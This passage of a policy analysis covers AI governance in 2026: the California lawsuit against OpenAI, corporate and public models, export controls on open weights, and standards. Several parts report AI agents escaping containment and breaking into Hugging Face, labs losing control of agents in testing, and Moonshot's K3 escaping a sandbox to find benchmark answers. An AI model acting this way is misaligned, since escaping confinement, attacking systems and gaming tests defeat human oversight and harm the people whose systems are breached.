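Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He said the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the Foundation is also a defendant, and that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

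The suit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on the memorandum. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe about $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state also wants injunctions, which could change how the company tests its models. No court has ruled yet. The case shows that the official who negotiated the nonprofit's powers no longer relies on them alone, and that he holds the nonprofit partly responsible for what the company did.

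In June 2026 OpenAI also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to Ghaffary and Larson (2026) in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general*. The special shares don't disappear when a company lists, and founders of other technology companies have kept control through similar shares. But after a listing, directors would have many more shareholders whose financial interests they must ignore when they decide on safety. If they postponed an important launch and the share price fell, a shareholder might sue, and a court would have to decide how much the mission-only rule protects the directors.

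### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general could set conditions when it grew. In 2023 it created its own outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares whose main function is to elect directors. The number of directors it could elect was designed to grow with time and the money Anthropic raised, up to a majority of the board. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

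The trust influences releases mostly through these appointments. It cannot halt a launch as OpenAI's committee can, and Anthropic's safety policy requires its approval only when the company relies on a "marginal risk" argument. The directors it elects have more freedom than OpenAI's because they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests, which OpenAI's directors must disregard on safety questions. The trust's independence is more credible, however, because it can select directors without sharing most of its own members with the company. No release is publicly known to have changed because of the trust.

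Selling shares to the public affects Anthropic's trust and makes it easier for stockholders to sue the company. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Such a majority is harder to assemble when there are more owners, but those owners are also more likely to care only about returns. Under Delaware law, stockholders who sue an unlisted public benefit corporation over its duty to balance interests must own at least 2% of its shares. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. A pension fund that thinks Anthropic is too cautious could then sue, as could a wealthy philanthropist who thinks it is reckless, but members of the public who own no shares still could not.

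### BLOOM and its restrictive licence

Public bodies and nonprofits can avoid such conflicts by building models themselves. The first large attempt was BLOOM, released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers built it during BigScience, a year-long project coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face. The French state provided computing time worth an estimated €3 million on its Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. It handled 46 human languages, including several African languages that commercial developers had mostly ignored.

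BigScience wanted to release BLOOM openly while restricting some uses, so it wrote a new licence. Users may not, for example, run the model to interpret medical results, predict crimes for the police, or make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. Anyone who shares an altered version must pass these restrictions on.

BLOOM's licence is hard to enforce because BigScience was a temporary group of volunteers with no way to see what people did with their copies. A fraudster would ignore the licence, while a careful hospital would obey it and give up a good use of the model. The licence still shows honest users what the makers consider wrong, and it gives the makers grounds to sue. Meta later attached its own list of banned uses to its Llama models, so the restrictions did not set BLOOM apart from commercial models for long.

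When researchers at Stanford University compared 30 models in late 2022, BLOOM came well behind the best from OpenAI. ChatGPT launched that November, and people who wanted to talk to an AI had little reason to choose a larger, clumsier model that needed several expensive chips to run.

### OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. It released its first OLMo model in February 2024 and the third generation, OLMo 3, in November 2025. Ai2 publishes each model's weights, training text, code and many intermediate versions. If OLMo gives a wrong answer about a medicine, researchers can use a tool built by Ai2 to search the training text for the source of the mistake, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for GPT-6 Astra.

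Ai2 first published its main collection of training text under its own licence, which restricted harmful uses. In April 2024 it replaced that licence with a more permissive, standard open-data licence. It releases its models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including in commercial products. For web text, Ai2 relied largely on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive whose crawler follows the robots.txt rules in place when it visits a page. The models work mainly in English.

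OLMo is small but does well for its size. In March 2025 Ai2 reported that a version with 32 billion parameters beat GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheap model from eight months earlier, on a set of academic tests. Ai2 estimated that training the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips and would cost about $2.75 million at market prices, excluding salaries and failed experiments. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years, about half of it from Nvidia, to build open models for science. Anthropic's computing commitments for a single year are more than two thousand times the yearly average of about $30 million.

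### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal technology universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The universities funded the model, which was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano. Its training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, a language with only tens of thousands of speakers. About 40% of the text is not in English.

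The developers took unusual care over data. They started from existing web archives and removed pages from sites whose owners were telling AI crawlers to stay away in January 2025, including pages collected years earlier, before the owners objected. They also removed personal details such as email addresses. They did not train the model to predict a small share of the words, which makes it harder for a model to repeat long passages word for word. People can still ask the developers to delete personal data after the release. For copies of the model already downloaded, the developers offer a filter that blocks such data in its answers, and they advise users to download an updated filter every six months.

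A company could have done all of this, but the Swiss method also covers text collected earlier, which the laboratories' shared signal against AI training does not. In 2025 members of the team found that a model trained without the opted-out pages lost almost nothing in general knowledge but did worse in fields such as medicine, where important publishers had opted out.

In the developers' own tests, the larger Apertus roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 model from July 2024 on general knowledge but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Training took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the AI Act's threshold for the most powerful models. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus to business customers, and a nonprofit called Public AI runs a free chat service. The developers planned regular updates and versions for law, health, climate and education.

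| | BLOOM | OLMo 3 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2022 | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Largest version | 176 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
| Main support | French public computing grant | Private endowment, then US government and Nvidia | Swiss public universities and supercomputer |
| Chips used in training | 384 from Nvidia | Up to 1,024 from Nvidia | About 4,000 from Nvidia |
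| Languages | 46 | Mainly English | More than 1,000 |
| Licence | Bans a list of uses | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

### Which release choices differed

The public and nonprofit developers differed from companies mainly in their choices about data and disclosure. They published enough about their training text for others to inspect it. Apertus left out sites that opted out after their text had been collected, and BLOOM and Apertus covered languages with few paying customers. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, but it didn't publish the training text, which could help competitors and copyright lawyers.

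Their choices about access were less distinctive, since Meta, OpenAI and several Chinese companies also give weights away. Like companies, the developers ran their own safety tests and judged the results good enough. None of the three projects is known to have postponed a release over safety concerns, although they had no quarterly revenue to lose by waiting. This may simply be because the models were weak, since a model well behind the frontier adds little to what criminals can already do.

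The Swiss team also wrote a charter of values for Apertus, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus, and surveyed Swiss residents about it. The developer set the agenda, as in Anthropic's consultation on rules for Claude.

### The case for public AI and the objections

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued since 2023 that governments should build AI models as an alternative to corporate ones, just as public broadcasters and libraries exist alongside private media. People would then have at least one model built to benefit them rather than to make money from them, and its developers would answer to a public body.

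The shutdown of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 was a more practical argument for publicly built models. If a Geneva hospital had built its records system on Fable, it would have lost access overnight because of a dispute in another country. If it had run Apertus on its own machines, it would have been unaffected. For some public services, a weaker model that stays available may be the better choice.

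Public bodies can afford to train a model like OLMo 3, which costs less than building a few kilometres of road, and universities already have supercomputers. But matching the best commercial models would cost many billions a year, and no public body has tried. The European Union plans to put €20 billion into "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, far more than it took to train Apertus, though companies will be among the main users.

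The capability gap is more serious, because it limits what the models are good for. A ministry could use Apertus to translate letters to residents or summarise planning rules. But Apertus would be a poor basis for School Scan, the imaginary free service that finds security holes in schools' software, if attackers were using a much stronger commercial model. Most people also choose the best free chatbot available, so a public model with a good data policy can have little effect because few people use it. Download figures do not measure how many people use a model, since one download may serve a whole company or sit unused on a student's laptop.

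An agency that only wants a model it can run itself can spend less by downloading a stronger commercial model with open weights and training it a little further on its own documents. Defenders of public models object that the agency would inherit the company's choices about data and values without being able to check them. This objection is convincing for a court or a health service that must explain where its system's knowledge came from, but less so for a town council that wants help with meeting minutes.

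Public models are not fully independent either. All three in the table ran on Nvidia chips, and OLMo has also used Google's cloud. In January 2025 the outgoing US administration announced a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including Switzerland, could buy. The next administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect. Switching to AMD chips, which an earlier OLMo model used for part of its training on a Finnish public supercomputer, would not have avoided the limits, because AMD is also American.

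Governments can also be bad owners. The White House has already intervened in its own testing centre and in NIST's guidance, and a government that paid for a national model might want to edit the model's answers too. Universities and independent nonprofits offer some protection against this, as long as their funding doesn't depend on pleasing a minister. Publishing the training text and intermediate versions also helps, because outsiders could then compare an edited model with its predecessor.

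No company has said that it changed a release because of BLOOM, OLMo or Apertus, so their influence on commercial releases belongs in the first row of the scale, "no change shown". They may be useful to regulators as evidence. If a laboratory claims that it cannot build a useful model without the pages of publishers who object, an official can now cite the Swiss results and ask in which subjects that is true.

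## Internal use, open weights and releases from abroad

Regulators, testers and public buyers have the most influence over a model that a company hosts itself and sells in their own country. They can do much less about a model that a laboratory keeps for its own staff, one whose weights anyone can download, or one that a company releases abroad.

### Models in internal use

Laboratories use their strongest models for their own coding and research, often months before any release. In 2026 outsiders learned about this largely through accidents. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best public model, and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face could not have bought or tested the unreleased model beforehand. By late August, Anthropic, Meta and the British testers at AISI had also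 announced serious containment failures, in which an agent escapes the environment meant to confine it, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

Some disclosure rules now cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use, but the public cannot request them. The law also requires developers to report incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in apparently injured nobody, so it might not have had to be reported. The EU's AI Act applies mostly to models that a company puts on the market. Its introduction exempts a company's own model from the duties on general-purpose models if the company uses it purely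 for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights.

At an event on 24 August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He asked for mandatory incident reporting with the ability to investigate, more visibility into internal deployments, and a government ready to respond. Of these, the power to investigate would probably add the most. A company's own report contains what it noticed and chose to include. An investigator could demand the logs and interview the engineers, as air accident investigators do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided which outside researchers could look at the evidence and for how long.

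Compulsion might reduce the access that developers give testers voluntarily. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute, which will initially draw on two agencies that also enforce rules on industry. LawAI warns that developers may hold back confidential information if one of these agencies, the Federal Network Agency, could use it to ask the European Commission for enforcement. It suggests that the institute share only general findings that do not identify a developer. This would protect access, but a tester who found a laboratory breaking the law could not report it.

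Outsiders have still had some effect on internal use. Companies in the White House's confidential review must restrict their own employees' access to a model while it is under review. METR's staff at Anthropic can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, and California is asking a court for injunctions that could change how OpenAI tests its models. But no American or European law requires a laboratory to ask permission before using a new model on its own systems. Rules that apply only at release also give a company a reason to delay or forgo release and keep using the model internally.

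### Where open weights can still be controlled

The June order against Anthropic worked because the company could switch its models off, but it would have achieved little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after developers have lost control of a model, but only if applied at the right points. A government can try to act before a model is published, at the services that host models, or through the supply of computing power.

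The best opportunity to act comes before a model's weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In between, American and British government testers examined the model. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and did better than the strongest earlier open model, according to NIST. The testers had eleven days at most and no power to postpone publication. The White House's pre-release review excludes open models. Tech Policy Press argues that banning such models would be a terrible idea, but that developers should have to reduce the risks before they publish.

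China has gone further in draft rules. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of leading models, including their weights. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on various measures. Companies already have to register such exports while the rules are in draft, though it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as an export. Access through an app or programming interface would stay outside the rules, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026).

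The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, which ChinaTalk pointed out gave companies a reason to publish quickly. Moonshot published the weights of its next model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, eleven days before the consultation closed, but it had promised that date in October and there is no evidence that it rushed. The licence may also be a formality, since The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the government will offer streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology.

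Hosting services are a weaker point of control, though they matter more for very large models. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty of the best gaming graphics cards can hold, so most users will rent access from a company that runs it on its own servers. Moonshot's licence requires hosting firms with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Although the clause is about money, it means Moonshot should know who its largest hosts are.

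In the summer, the US administration was considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* by the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026). Such an order would bind Hugging Face and Amazon, but it would not cover hosting firms in countries that declined to copy the rule, or copies on private machines. Sharma adds that an outright ban on downloads may not be lawful. The limits that Congress has passed work through the government's own purchasing, such as a requirement to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

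Limits on computing affect future models more than those already trained. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in China's draft, and ChinaTalk describes the country's laboratories as short of computing. American chip controls are probably part of the reason. But the controls have large gaps if the White House is right that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips and trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which would have saved it a good deal of computing.

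In July Anthropic, whose models compete with open ones, called for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of this kind, and mandatory testing of powerful open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds the company's security concerns credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

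None of these measures can recall a model once its weights are published. AISI describes the danger as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" and estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder. If a laboratory restricts a closed model that is good at hacking, defenders therefore have roughly that long to repair their systems before an open model matches it.

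### The hacking skills Moonshot removed

A developer can also restrain itself before publishing a model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security holes, although nobody was training it to hack. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) attributes the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

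Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal by having the model take over real software, such as the Linux kernel, through recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the cuts removed just a sixth of the new model's gain. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An attacker looking for the best free tool would therefore have done slightly better with V4.1-Flash. No DeepSeek model reaches two trillion parameters, so V4.1-Flash would also fall below the size threshold in China's draft, though it might count as one of the world's top ten.

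Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its evidence that K3.1 Pro meets this aim is that the model is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This limit depends on what other companies release. If a closed laboratory released a far more dangerous model, Moonshot could publish something nearly as dangerous a few months later without breaking its principle.

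It is hard to establish why Moonshot showed this restraint. K3 had embarrassed the company in August by escaping from a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online, and Washington was putting pressure on it. China's draft rules, published a week before K3.1 Pro, would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that search for vulnerabilities (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). A week is too short to filter the data, train two versions of such a large model and compare them, so the published draft cannot have been the original cause. But the commerce ministry had reportedly been discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu since July (Trivium China, *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*), and Moonshot may well have guessed where policy was heading.

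Its competitors took similar steps. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its new flagship without publishing the weights. Alibaba also had a commercial reason, since customers who can't download a model have to use Alibaba's own service. Beijing probably influenced at least the later decisions. Moonshot's cuts are a change in safeguards, but no public evidence links them to an institution, so for now the case stays in the first row of the scale of influence.

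### Substitution in June 2026

Rules in one country can also push users towards another country's models. Anthropic's Fable was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, which came close to a natural experiment. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that the shutdown boosted Chinese developers of open models. That is plausible, but public usage figures do not isolate those weeks. In mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The article describes an eighteen-month rise, so the shutdown probably explains little of that share. OpenRouter's figures also leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

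Fable's customers had little reason to switch to a foreign model in June. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights that month, but American government testers judged it comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, a model about six months older, according to National Law Review. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was newer than Opus 4.6. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter that began on 1 July, which suggests that few large customers left permanently.

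A similar order would probably have a larger effect now. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026), but Moonshot released K3 in July. Three days after launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because its computers couldn't handle the demand (Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Fable had been back for two weeks by then, so the shutdown can't explain much of that demand. But the demand shows that customers who lost an American model would have an alternative. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

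### Whether a large market makes foreign firms comply

The opposing argument is that foreign companies obey the rules of a large market because they want to sell there. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the European version of this the "Brussels effect". In 2023 OpenAI met the Italian regulator's conditions within a month to get ChatGPT back online, which fits the argument well. But DeepSeek, with no paying subscribers in Europe to lose, rejected the same regulator's authority, and Italians can still download its weights. No large Chinese laboratory appeared on the Commission's list of signatories to the code of practice.

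Threatening market access therefore seems to work on companies with sales to lose, and Chinese laboratories now have more sales than before. Sharma reports that Moonshot's paid API revenue has tripled since K3's release, and Z.ai sells through Amazon's cloud. If Europe threatened those sales, the companies would have a reason to negotiate. But even if Europe stopped Moonshot from selling its own service, it could not stop a hosting firm in another country from offering the same model.

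Governments can also pressure countries that adopt a model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Some people in China hope its open models will bring it influence abroad. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, argues that countries that take up these models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Sharma thinks that dependence on China's models is still shallow, because a ministry could switch to an American one within a few months, but that it will deepen if engineers and tools build up around the Chinese models.

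### Model generations and the time a standard takes

Even where an institution has full legal power, the models may change before its rules are ready. The average harmonised European standard took 6.1 years from request to citation, according to 2024 figures in CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*. The Commission took 1.7 years to adopt its request, the two standards bodies took at least 3.1 years to write the text, and publication and citation took another 1.2 years. CEN and CENELEC argue from these figures that they are not responsible for about half of the delay. Their argument has merit, since they draft ordinary European standards in about 2.6 years.

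Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. On that schedule, a laboratory could go through many models while Europe finished one document.

| Process | Time | Number of 99-day intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, 2024 average | 6.1 years | About 22 |
| The Commission's proposed target | 4 years | About 15 |
| Drafting an ordinary European standard | 2.6 years | About 10 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A little over 9 months | About 3 |

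K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, which raised its score on Moonshot's exploit test from 33.3% to 81%, even after the cuts, though some people would not call it a new generation. OpenAI's models changed as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed AISI's Zero Energy test, went on general release in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which passed it, followed in September. Help Net Security reports that the median cost of a successful attack fell from $429 to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

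A standard that fixes a particular test, score or model size is of little use at this speed. If a European committee had chosen Zero Energy to measure hacking ability in July 2026, its test would have separated strong models from weak ones for about two months. A requirement to inspect a model's written reasoning would also lose value as models learn to solve hard problems without writing the steps down. China's two-trillion-parameter threshold may soon be out of date too. Only four Chinese models had passed it by October, but Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the rule could soon cover routine releases.

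Standards that govern what people do last much longer. A company using ShortList, the imaginary hiring tool, can measure how many men and women it recommends, keep the results and name someone who can overrule it, whichever model the tool uses. Rules on how to report incidents, disclose the conditions of an evaluation and sign images to show where they came from don't depend on a particular model either. Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are of this kind, so a late standard on record-keeping will still be useful when it arrives.

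A standard that is slow to revise could keep its test methods current by referring to a list that a faster body updates. For instance, it could require companies to use the attack methods AISI published most recently. The drawback, as with the Texas law that refers to NIST's framework, is that whoever edits the list can change the rule without a vote.
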